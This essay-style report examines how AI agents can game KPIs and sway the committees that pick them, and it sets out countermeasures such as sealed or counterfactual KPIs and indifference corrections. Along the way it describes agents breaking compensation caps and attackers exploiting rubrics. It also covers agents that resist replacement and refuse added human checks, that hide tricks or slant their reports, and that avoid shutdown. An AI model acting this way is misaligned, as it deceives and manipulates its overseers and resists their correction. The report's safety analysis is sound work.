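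Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, call one of their tests "KPI gaming". Five customer-service agents, responsible for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation, deal with the same customer in turn. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applies to the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild performance pressure and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. Under strong pressure, they also made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often.

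The difference of five runs isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The strong condition also changes several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The high rate under mild pressure is more informative, and all ten models in the test exceeded the cap at least once. The agents didn't need a plan to do this, since each payment could be within the agent's own limit while the total broke the rule. But the cap and the agents' performance measures were fixed in advance, so this was gaming too.

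Qin and colleagues tested rubrics written by language models, which were also fixed before anyone exploited them. Each task called for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence couldn't support. One model wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence, and an attacking model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

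In one task, the evidence contained no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19. Under the rubric, this was a reason to put the probability at zero, and answers that did so got full marks on one criterion. The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The measured rate of exploitation depends heavily on how the answers are checked. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, three configurations of the checking model found exploitation in 33.3, 66.7 and 75.6 per cent of cases. An organisation that finds exploits at similar rates will want to keep revising its criteria, and the agent's conduct can affect them at each revision.

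### Objecting to decisions about one's own work

An agent may also contest its operators' decisions openly. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested how often agents do this when the decision concerns their own work. They trained open models on different sets of written principles, including one that describes a virtuous agent with projects and dignity of its own and one that describes a subordinate agent that takes its goals from people.

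In the first workplace test, each agent served as an assistant in six fictional organisations and read in its inbox that managers had decided to replace it, adopt a direction opposed to its goal, require approval for its actions, set aside its plan or withdraw some of its tools. Another model judged whether the agent then acted against the decision. Asking politely for reconsideration counted, as did leaking documents or threatening a manager. Versions of the model Qwen3.5 resisted their own replacement in 32.7 to 57.3 per cent of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them.

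In the second test, a simulated colleague or manager pressed the agent over several messages to give something up. A judge scored the agent's resistance from 1, for agreeing at once, to 10, for refusing and taking steps to keep what it had. The virtuous version averaged 5.95 and the subordinate version 3.85. A version trained only to be helpful averaged 4.83, so training on the subordinate principles reduced an existing tendency to resist.

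One of these conversations resembles a dispute over a KPI. A document-review agent at a fictional law firm made final decisions on its own, and staff checked about 2 per cent of them. When a junior partner proposed a human check on every decision, the agent cited its current success rate and offered a trial on 500 documents. When pressed, it argued that staff already agreed with it 99.1 per cent of the time, and it later refused the change outright. The figure was accurate, but it came from the spot checks that the partner wanted to replace. An agent could similarly defend an easy KPI by citing its high score as proof that a harder one is unnecessary.

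None of the five decisions in the inbox test involved choosing a KPI, and the scores measure how often agents objected, not whether an objection would have changed anyone's mind. Many of the objections were also open and polite, which is how most organisations would want an agent to disagree. The differences between versions still matter to an auditor, because a committee that has only worked with a compliant version may be easier to sway than the auditor would infer from its record.

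### How far a report might move a committee

Studies of persuasion give a rough idea of how successful such an agent might be, although they mostly concern opinions on public policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

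| Human persuaders | Shift by the humans | Extra shift by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't significantly improve. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. An agent that can attach a long appendix and answer every committee member's questions within seconds would therefore have an advantage that an agent limited to a one-page report probably wouldn't.

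Because a committee votes, how many opponents switch sides matters more than how far they move on an agreement scale. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders. The advantage extended to behaviour, as the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

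Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Kalla found a 1-point shift after eight weeks of covert argument, whereas one open conversation produced a 21-point shift. In the invented example of the support agent, slanting its report benefits the agent if the shift exceeds 12.5 points, or just over 3 points if the KPI lasts for four quarters. Of the two shifts, only the 21-point one exceeds these thresholds.

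Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. KPI committees have less of this protection, because the organisation puts the agent's report on the agenda and expects members to read it.

On the other hand, a report is usually a single message to people who know the business. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies whose results depended mostly on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a one-off message.

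Tadepalli's main argument is that persuasion this strong has appeared in studies but not outside them. That is a good reason not to apply the experimental figures directly to a committee. It is weaker evidence that committees are safe, because hardly anyone looks for signs of AI influence in KPI meetings, whereas many people look for them in elections.

Committees may also ask a language model to summarise the agent's report or draw up a shortlist of KPIs, and that model can be misled too. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models 24 tasks, such as finding the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. The models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time without advice, 91 per cent with helpful advice from another model, and about 31 per cent with malicious advice.

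When the researchers asked the models to put a value on following each piece of advice, the average was positive for helpful advice and negative for malicious advice. The models could therefore often recognise bad advice, but they followed it anyway in the main experiment. The adviser in these tasks had instructions to mislead, which a support agent wouldn't normally have.

Advice can also have more influence when it comes from someone with power over the recipient. In another test by Ma and colleagues, an AI reviewer had to find the cause of an incident that somebody had wrongly blamed on an outside supplier. The reviewer endorsed the false explanation in 1.7 per cent of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20.0 per cent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. In the vice-president's case, the reviewer also opened fewer of the records that would have revealed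 the error. A support agent has no such power over the model that drafts its KPIs, but the manager whose bonus depends on ticket closures may well have it, and would also prefer the agent to keep the easier KPI.

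## Fixing the KPI in advance or by what would have been chosen

A company whose KPI committee is easy to sway can choose the KPI in a way that makes swaying the committee pointless, instead of training the committee to resist. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions someone might give a new agent.

Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote an hour ago on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the agent properly obeys, it can learn its goal but not change it, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody will write in an hour's time, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write on the paper itself. If the instruction refers to what somebody would have written in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write on the paper,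 but it learns nothing from this about what somebody would otherwise have written.

In an ordinary KPI review, a company chooses the KPI after deploying the agent, so the agent can influence the choice. The company can reduce this influence by fixing the KPI before deployment, or by working out which KPI it would have chosen without the agent's influence.

### Deriving the KPI from a default policy

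Armstrong and colleagues turn the last envelope into a general method. It takes any learning process ρ and a default policy π, and gives each environment the reward functions that ρ would have produced if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ), summed over the complete histories h_n.

For a given environment, η_π averages over the reward functions that ρ would give after each complete history, weighting each history by how likely it would be if the agent followed the default policy. The real agent doesn't have to follow that policy. Because η_π depends only on the environment, the new process is uninfluenceable, however riggable ρ was.

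If the support agent's default policy is straight reporting, η_π assigns ticket closure (C) to the committees that are firm for closure. It assigns customer retention (T) to those firm for retention and to the swayable ones, which would have picked T after a straight report. C now has a probability of 0.5 whatever the agent writes. A straight report is still worth 6, but the value of a slanted one falls from 8.2 to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, one point less than a straight report.

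The same method also works for the inverted chart, which let an agent steer the board without changing the odds. If the default is the straight template, high demand leads to the cost KPI whichever chart the board sees, and the agent scores 2 with either chart.

A causal graph of this method needs two histories, one real and one hypothetical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls such a diagram a twin network. For KPI choice it looks like this:

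```
default policy    →  default history
environment μ     →  default history  →  reward function R
agent's policy    →  actions          →  history h
environment μ     →  observations     →  history h
R and h           →  reward r
```

No path leads from the agent's policy to R. However, the committee's announcement no longer settles which KPI counts. If the agent slants its report and the committee picks C, the chance that the committee would have picked C anyway is 5/9, so the agent's reward function weights R_C by 5/9 and R_T by 4/9. The agent then has to plan the next quarter without knowing which KPI will count, which it would have known if it had given a straight report.

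Everitt and colleagues similarly find that, under their assumptions, an agent of this type has a reason to affect its actual reward function only to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. They warn that this incentive can also cause problems, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates its user. A support agent might read committee members' private messages to find out which kind of committee it faces, so the company still has to restrict its access.

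### Any default stops the slanting, but not every default gives a good KPI

The table applies the method to the support agent, using different defaults. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a committee with no report keeps last quarter's KPI, which was C.

| Default policy | Chance of C | Straight report is worth | Slanted report is worth | KPI differs from the committee's choice after a straight report |
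|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight report | 50% | 6 | 5 | Never |
| Slanted report | 90% | 9.2 | 8.2 | 40% of cases |
| No report | 100% | 10 | 9 | 50% of cases |

Slanting its report loses the agent a point in every row, even when the default is itself a slanted report. An auditor who checks only that the agent gains nothing by slanting would therefore approve all three, although two of them often give the agent a KPI that a well-informed committee would have rejected.

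For many companies, it's hard to interpret a default in which the agent is switched off, even though that sounds like the most neutral choice. If the agent handles all the tickets, a committee without it would have spent the meeting discussing how to hire staff. Carroll and colleagues concede that it's hard in practice to say what an AI system's inaction would be. They also point out that people's preferences don't necessarily develop well without the system, so an objective tied to that development gives up any improvement the system could have brought. Similarly, a KPI committee that never hears from the agent misses its honest discoveries along with its slanted ones.

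Everitt and colleagues suggest a default that influences the reward function as little as possible. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the default is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. For a support agent, the nearest equivalent is probably to report the same figures, in the same order, that the company used before it had the agent.

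The default can also be a policy that nobody would want the agent to follow routinely. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that is supposed to hand out wristbands at a concert to people old enough to drink. Later it earns reward by serving drinks to anyone with a wristband, so it gives one to everybody. The remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked their identity card. Actually checking everyone would be a poor policy, because the robot loses a point for each check. It works well as a default because it ties the reward to the customer's age, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

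A company could similarly use "the agent sends the committee every case file" as its default. No committee would read them all each quarter, but if the committee occasionally read a random sample in full, the company would have some idea of what the committee would choose under that default.

### Sealed KPIs, outside facts and comparison units

Each arrangement has a drawback in the online shop example. The board wants the KPI that is difficult at current demand. The agent scores 2 on that KPI and would score 10 on the other.

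| How the shop sets the KPI | Quarters with the intended KPI | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| The board reads the agent's straight chart | 100% | 2 |
| The board reads the agent's inverted chart | 0% | 10 |
| The board seals the cost KPI before anyone knows demand | 50% | 6 |
| A written rule applies to the number of orders | 100% | 2 |
| The shop copies a comparison shop whose demand matches 90% of the time | 90% | 2.8 |

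Sealing the KPI is better than leaving the choice to a board that the agent can fool, but a sealed KPI can't reflect what the board would have learned later. The board has to decide how long the seal lasts, and a longer period gives the KPI more time to become outdated. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once and then serves them indefinitely. If the user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because the chatbot may have entrenched the patterns by then. Likewise, a committee that has seen only closure figures for a year may seal ticket closure as the KPI for another year.

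The committee also has to seal the KPI before the agent does anything that the committee could take into account. If it seals next year's KPI in December after reading this year's reports, an agent that starts in January cannot influence the KPI, but an agent that has worked all year and will be rewarded on next year's score could have influenced it until then.

A company can reduce staleness by sealing a rule for choosing the KPI instead of the KPI itself, as the shop does when it ties the choice to the number of orders. The rule can respond to new facts without anyone having to use judgement, but someone has to think of the relevant facts beforehand. The agent can also gain influence over those facts later. For example, a contract that sets the KPI stops being a safe basis for the choice if the agent drafts its renewal.

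With a comparison unit, the company leaves one team without the agent, lets a committee choose a KPI from that team's figures, and uses the same KPI to score the agent elsewhere. This keeps human judgement about current conditions, but the teams may differ. If the support agent's own committee and the comparison committee were independent draws from the original mix of committees, their choices after straight reports would agree only half the time. The company should therefore choose a unit with similar customers and products, ideally at random from several that qualify.

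The staff in the comparison unit are also measured, and may hold back or lobby like the store managers and executives in earlier studies. That could make the agent's KPI a bad one, even though it wouldn't make the KPI depend on the agent.

### Withholding the report at random

KPIs chosen by a default policy leave people with no control over the agent in the actual world, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. If a committee changes its mind for a good reason that wouldn't have arisen under the default, the agent ignores the change. Their alternative for the concert robot relies on humans rechecking 1 per cent of customers at random. The robot gains or loses reward for serving a drink only if a human has checked that customer. It can't affect who gets a human check, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward.

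In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply a similar idea to an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the AI for accuracy. When people read the answer, the reward is zero. The AI therefore has nothing to gain from affecting its readers.

In the experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if a prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

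A company with forty support teams could adapt this to KPIs. Each quarter it would pick four teams at random, withhold the agent's report from their committees, and count the agent's score in those teams only. It would keep the selection secret until the quarter ended. The agent would still work on whichever KPI each committee announced, since any team might be one that counts. It would gain nothing by slanting its reports, because the committees of the teams that count would not have read them.

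This gives the committees real control, but it discards nine-tenths of the scores. It also removes the agent's reason to write a useful report, so the company would have to reward accurate reports separately. The agent must not be able to tell which teams count, because if it can see which committees never opened its report, it can neglect the other thirty-six teams.

### When influence leaks back in

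Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second AI the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If people read the second answer, the first AI is still predicting a world that an AI has influenced. The same problem arises if a company withholds one agent's report but gives the committee a report from another copy of that agent.

An auditor can use the rule for when influence benefits the agent to decide how much leakage to tolerate. Suppose a comparison committee chooses the support agent's KPI, and a slanted report reaches that committee with probability s, perhaps because a manager forwards it. If the mix of committees is the same as before, slanting raises the chance of C by 0.4s, which is worth 3.2s points to the agent. Slanting also loses the agent one point, so it is worthwhile only if s is above 31 per cent. If the KPI lasts for four quarters, that threshold falls to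 about 8 per cent.

Sharing one comparison unit makes this worse. If a single committee sets the KPI for thirty-nine teams, the same agent collects the reward in all of them, and it needs to slant only one report to reach the committee, then a leak of just 0.8 per cent makes slanting worthwhile for the agent. Several comparison units, each setting the KPI for a few teams, would make any single leak less valuable.

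A company without a comparison unit has to estimate what its committee would have chosen, and the agent can affect the estimate. When a slanted report leads to C, the correct estimate is a 44 per cent chance that the committee would otherwise have picked T. Let w be the weight the company gives to T in such cases. A slanted report is worth 8.2 − 7.2w, so the agent gains by slanting if w is below about 31 per cent. Suppose that half of all committees are firm for closure and 40 per cent are swayable. A company that got the first figure right would still set w below this threshold if it thought that fewer than 22 per cent were swayable.

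Asking the committee members what they would have chosen is a weak check, since people who have just dealt with a manipulative agent often think it was helpful. Their choices from before the agent arrived would be a better guide, provided the committee still responds to reports in the same way. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that, if the causes behind its reward function are stable and work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds, an agent can learn what that function would have been in the hypothetical one. A new chair or a new product line could break that assumption.

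### What counts as a decision

Armstrong and colleagues note that an uninfluenceable process requires people to specify a lot rigorously in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent". This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect words to the things they refer to.

A rule such as "the committee decides" needs the same care. Suppose most members agree by email on Monday to use retention, but too few attend Thursday's meeting for a valid vote, so last quarter's KPI stays in force. If the rule doesn't specify whether the emails count, whoever interprets it afterwards chooses the KPI. If the agent also manages the members' calendars, it may be able to prevent the vote. A usable rule would specify who chooses, which document records their choice, the deadline, and what happens if the document doesn't exist. The fallback shouldn't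 be the KPI that the agent finds easier, or the agent will have a reason to prevent the document from being written.

A rule based on what the committee would have chosen "without the agent's influence" needs still more detail, such as whether a manager's presentation counts as the agent's influence if its charts came from the agent's dashboard.

### A fixed KPI can still reward manipulation

Koen Holtman, the commenter who imagined an agent drugging its supervisor to collect smiles, gives a similar example in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). An agent's owners want it to make people happy, so they first reward it for the number of people smiling. Once it exploits this, they have to exclude people on smile-inducing drugs from the count. Uninfluenceability doesn't prevent such exploits, because it protects only the choice of reward function.

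If a company commits to using the committee's satisfaction score as the agent's KPI for the next three years, the agent benefits from manipulating the committee, for example by leaving out bad news or learning which members like hearing their own ideas repeated.

An agent may have a reason to influence the committee even when its KPI doesn't mention the committee. Holtman distinguishes direct incentives, which a design can remove, from indirect ones that remain. In one example, an agent whose current goal is to make paperclips is indifferent to which new reward functions people send it through a terminal, but it might still dismantle the terminal for its metal. Similarly, a support agent whose KPI is a sealed ticket count has no reason to lobby for another KPI, but it still benefits if the committee gives it more computing power or sends difficult customers elsewhere.

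Fixing a reward function can even give an agent a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would have reason to push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Similarly, if a company fixes "number of departments using the agent" as a KPI in advance, many departments could end up using the agent and regretting it.

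The same commenter objected to priors that rule out real influence. If a company assumes that no committee can be swayed, every committee in its model has a settled preference, and the original process is uninfluenceable for that prior. In the estimate above, this amounts to setting w to zero, which makes a slanted report worth 8.2 again. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if an agent's model of the world is wrong, their methods have to use that model instead of the true one. A company that calculates the counterfactual from its own mistaken assumptions can therefore leave a trained agent with the old incentive to slant reports.

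Giving the agent the false prior as well might stop it from deliberately slanting reports, but training could still reinforce slanting that happened to work. Keeping the report away from the people who choose the KPI is safer than relying on the agent to believe that they won't respond to it.

### Tampering with the KPI or with what goes into it

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and this distinction helps to show how far the smile example counts against sealed KPIs. In input tampering, the function stays the same, but the agent changes how the information it receives relates to the facts that information is supposed to reflect.

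They illustrate input tampering with a version of their grid in which the agent sees only four squares at a time. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal. A better way of choosing between rocks and diamonds wouldn't help, because the reward function already favours diamonds.

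A support agent could do any of the following:

| What the agent does | What it interferes with | What protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slants a report so that the committee picks ticket closure | The choice of KPI | A sealed KPI, an outside fact or a comparison unit |
| Flatters the people whose ratings are its KPI | The input to the KPI | Raters whom it can't reach, and records of how it earned the rating |
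| Closes tickets after useless replies | Neither, since this is KPI gaming | A KPI that measures the work better |

To protect the reward function's inputs, Everitt and colleagues consider rewards based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a function can give no reward for diamonds if the record shows that the agent went to fetch the pictures first. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but the simplest one rewards only that policy, and a company that knew the policy could program it directly. In practice, a company could discount satisfaction ratings if the logs show that the agent contacted the raters privately. This wouldn't protect the choice of KPI, because the old reward function can't penalise the agent once the agent has replaced it. A company needs to protect both the inputs and the choice of KPI, and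 it can combine the two protections.

Another proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its camera lens with pictures still needs to know where the real diamonds are to plan, so its beliefs may remain accurate even when the camera view is misleading. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and most KPI committees probably can't design one that does yet.

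Holtman adds two measures that a company could use more easily. The first caps the reward, so that the agent can't earn more by falsifying a figure than by doing very good work. The second penalises detected tampering by a multiple of the most that tampering could gain. If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, a penalty of 200 times the maximum gain still makes the expected loss twice that gain. However, flattery is harder to penalise than a break-in, because the company has to recognise it first.

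Another approach treats the committee's opinion as something the agent shouldn't use as a means to higher reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their method rewards an agent for the effects of its actions, but calculates those effects as if the delicate part had developed the way it would after a default action. They present Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method as a special case of theirs.

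For a satisfaction KPI, this means asking how a committee that had received only honest reports would rate the work the agent did. A company could approximate the answer for one quarter by showing the work to raters who have never heard from the agent. This is much harder over several quarters, because the agent's work in spring changes the backlog, which affects both the summer's results and the committee's opinion of the agent. The company wants to count only the effect on results, but no experiment can let the backlog change for the results while holding it fixed for the committee. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so the company would have to rely on a model of its committee.

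Their method also removes only the agent's incentive to influence the committee. The agent may still change members' opinions as a side effect of its work, so the method is safe only if those opinions are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable opinions to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. The opinions of a committee that reads the agent's reports every quarter may be less stable.

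If the company wants committee members to be satisfied as an end in itself, and doesn't use their ratings to measure anything else, flattery that pleases them isn't tampering. The agent is doing what the KPI rewards, and the company needs a different KPI.

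## Letting operators revise KPIs without rewarding influence

A company needs to be able to replace a KPI that turns out to reward flattery. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons to change an agent's goal after deployment. The designers may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned something other than what they specified, or they may now want something else. A sealed KPI blocks all three corrections until the seal expires. But Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

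The conflict is worst when the agent's own conduct is the reason for a revision. Suppose the support agent discovers that a canned reply closes tickets. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that honest work earns it 10 points a quarter on ticket closure and the canned reply earns 20. If the committee notices at the end of the first quarter, it switches the KPI to customer retention, on which the agent earns 2. The agent loses 1 point a quarter if it hides the trick.

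| What the agent does | First quarter | Next three quarters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly, and the KPI stays | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Uses the trick openly, and the committee replaces the KPI | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Uses the trick and hides it, and the KPI stays | 19 | 57 | 76 |

The committee's power to revise the KPI helps by making open use of the trick worth less than honest work. But it also makes hiding the trick worth 50 points more than using it openly. If nobody could revise the KPI, the agent would use the trick openly for 80 points and have no reason to hide it.

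Training can teach an agent to influence the committee's choice of KPIs only if it credits the agent's first-quarter actions with reward from later quarters. Cursor's coding agent probably wasn't trained this way. Each remedy below tries to let the committee keep revising KPIs while removing the agent's incentive to influence the revisions.

### Cancelling the gain from influence

Armstrong and colleagues show in an appendix that simple algebra can make any riggable process unriggable. They choose a default policy and work out the expected reward function it leads to. Whenever the agent does something that would shift this expectation, they add a correction that shifts it back.

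For the support agent, let the default be a straight report. A slanted one shifts the expected reward function by 0.4 R_C − 0.4 R_T, so the company adds 0.4 R_T − 0.4 R_C to whichever KPI the committee picks:

| Committee's choice after a slanted report | Reward function after the correction | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket closure (90%) | 0.6 R_C + 0.4 R_T | 5.8 |
| Customer retention (10%) | 1.4 R_T − 0.4 R_C | −2.2 |

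Slanting is now worth 0.9 × 5.8 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 5, compared with 6 for a straight report.

The KPI in the second row is strange because it takes points away for closing tickets. Armstrong and colleagues point out that their construction can produce such negative weights. The figure of 5 assumes that the agent does its best on both measures, but an agent with this reward function would rather close fewer tickets. Suppose the closure score is the number of tickets closed per day minus a target of 40, so that closing none scores −40. If the agent slants its report and the committee picks retention, the agent can ignore every ticket and score 17.8. That raises the value of slanting to 7, which is more than the agent earns with a straight report. Ignoring tickets would presumably lose customers, but slanting would still be worthwhile unless the retention score fell from 1 to below about −6.

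The corrected process is unriggable, so here too the agent gains from influence without shifting the expected reward function. A company could avoid the negative weights by deducting a fixed 3.2 points for a slanted report, which also makes slanting worth 5. This leaves the process riggable but removes the gain.

With either correction, the company has to recognise slanted reports and know how its committee responds to each style of report. If the company believes that slanting shifts the choice by d instead of the true 0.4, slanting is worth 8.2 − 8d, and the agent will slant if d is below 0.275. The correction therefore fails if the company underestimates the shift by more than 12.5 percentage points.

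The algebraic correction treats honest influence in the same way. If sound evidence raises the chance that the committee picks retention from 0.5 to 0.9, and the committee does pick it, the agent's actual reward function becomes 0.6 R_T + 0.4 R_C. The agent is still partly optimising the KPI that the committee rejected, even though the committee's decision was well informed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose giving the agent a one-off reward when people replace its reward function R with R′. This reward equals what the agent could have expected to earn under R, minus what it now expects to earn under R′. They prove that until the switch, the agent acts as if R would last forever, and that afterwards it maximises R′.

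In the canned-reply example, the agent expected 60 more points on closure and now expects 6 on retention, so it receives 54 to make up the difference. Using the trick openly is then worth 80 points in total, while hiding it is still worth 76, so the agent has no reason to hide it.

However, the agent still has an incentive to use the trick. If the company credited only the 30 points that honest work would have earned in those three quarters, using the trick openly would be worth 50 points, and the agent would go back to hiding it. To make the agent willing to be caught, the company has to credit at least 56 of the 60 points that the trick would have brought in. These points are only numbers in a training process, so they cost the company no money, but they do reinforce the trick. If the company also keeps whichever version of the agent has the highest total, it will keep the versions that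 are best at finding tricks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the correction isn't stable. Deleting it would neither raise nor lower the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest letting the agent keep a small fraction of its expected reward under R′. At 1 per cent, the support agent would gain 0.08 points a quarter from ending up with closure instead of retention. This gives it a small incentive to influence the committee's choice, which could matter if it can slant a report without losing any reward.

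### Making every KPI equally easy

The agent gains from influencing the choice of KPI when the shift in probability times the gap in attainable score exceeds the score it loses by exerting that influence. A company could therefore try to close the gap. If the support agent can score 10 on closure and 2 on retention, the company divides the closure score by 10 and the retention score by 2, so that the agent can earn 1 on either. The agent's expected score is then 1 if it reports honestly and 0.86 if it slants its report.

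Rescaling leaves the process as riggable as before, because it is a relabelling in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, and the committee still responds to slanted reports. It removes only this agent's incentive to slant them, and only at its present level of ability. If a software update lets the agent score 20 on closure, a straight report is worth 1.5 and a slanted one 1.76, so the agent slants again until somebody recalculates the scale.

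The company also has to find out what the agent can attain on each KPI, and the obvious way is to test it, such as with a one-month trial. If the agent scores 1 on retention when it could have scored 2, the company will divide later retention scores by 1 instead of 2, which doubles the agent's reward on that KPI for as long as the scale lasts. Reward is then easier to earn on retention, so the agent also has a reason to steer the committee towards it. Since a new weighting counts as a new reward function, the trial gives the agent another way to rig the process. The company could estimate attainable scores from other agents instead, but any difference in ability between them and this agent would reopen the gap in attainable reward between KPIs.

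Scaling does not fix the inverted chart in the online shop, because the two KPIs are already equally easy on average. The agent gains by being given each KPI at the right time. To remove that gain, the company would need a different scale for each level of demand, which it could apply only if it knew the demand.

### Judging plans by the KPI in force

Everitt and colleagues discuss a method that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent always judges its plans by its current reward function, even the parts it would carry out after the function has changed. It therefore gains nothing from having an easier reward function later.

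Whether this helps depends on what the agent expects to do after the change. Suppose closure is the KPI in force when the support agent writes its report. The agent can score 10 on closure if it spends the quarter on closure, and 4 if it spends the quarter on retention. Slanting the report again lowers the score by one point.

An agent that foresees the change knows it will spend the next quarter on retention if the committee picks retention. Judged by closure, a straight report is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and a slanted one is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, so the agent slants the report to keep itself working on closure. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it will keep pursuing closure whatever the committee decides. It values a straight report at 10 and a slanted one at 9, so it reports straight. If the committee picks retention, the agent switches without having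 resisted.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that foresees the change avoids the user, while an agent that ignores the coming change gets the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided two assumptions hold. First, the reward function may affect the world only through the agent's actions. A KPI breaks this assumption if managers send the agent different customers, or give it a bigger budget, depending on its KPI. Second, the agent's reward must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force. A bonus for keeping the same KPI all year would break the second assumption.

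A company that buys an agent may not know whether the agent ignores or foresees changes to its KPIs. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm matters. Q-learning, which values an action by the best the agent could do next, may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method based on what the agent actually does next, may produce agents that foresee them. Modern agents go through several kinds of training, so an auditor would probably have to test the agent, for example by checking whether its reports change when it learns that a KPI review is coming.

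Ignoring the change also creates problems. An agent that doesn't expect to work on retention next quarter has no reason to keep the customer notes it will then need, and it might offend customers in ways it can't undo. It also won't protect its KPI from accidents, such as a typo in a configuration file. An agent that is learning an uncertain goal would prepare for several possible KPIs, but it may disregard a genuine revision if its learning process treats the revision as uninformative.

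Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable process for learning the agent's goal with an agent that ignores the possibility that people will alter that process. If the process causes problems, people can replace it with one that outputs the current reward function. For KPIs, the organisation would use a sealed or counterfactual rule in normal times and give operators an override that the agent leaves out of its plans.

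### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson offers a newer way to make an agent accept changes it can foresee. The main example is a grid in which the agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. The agent can refuse the request, or press a button elsewhere that prevents such requests. Without any safeguard, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses. If the designers forbid refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

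A company that rewards its agent for each exploit it reports would have the same problem as those last designers, because the agent would have a reason to create exploits to report.

Hudson's solution starts by giving the agent a way to refuse any update without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to give up even a little reward to block updates in some other way. Next, the designers estimate how much reward each action would lead to if the agent refused, and give the agent that amount immediately, whether or not it refuses. Finally, they add a small extra reward for accepting. In the grid, the agent then does best by walking straight to the target and accepting a shutdown if one is requested.

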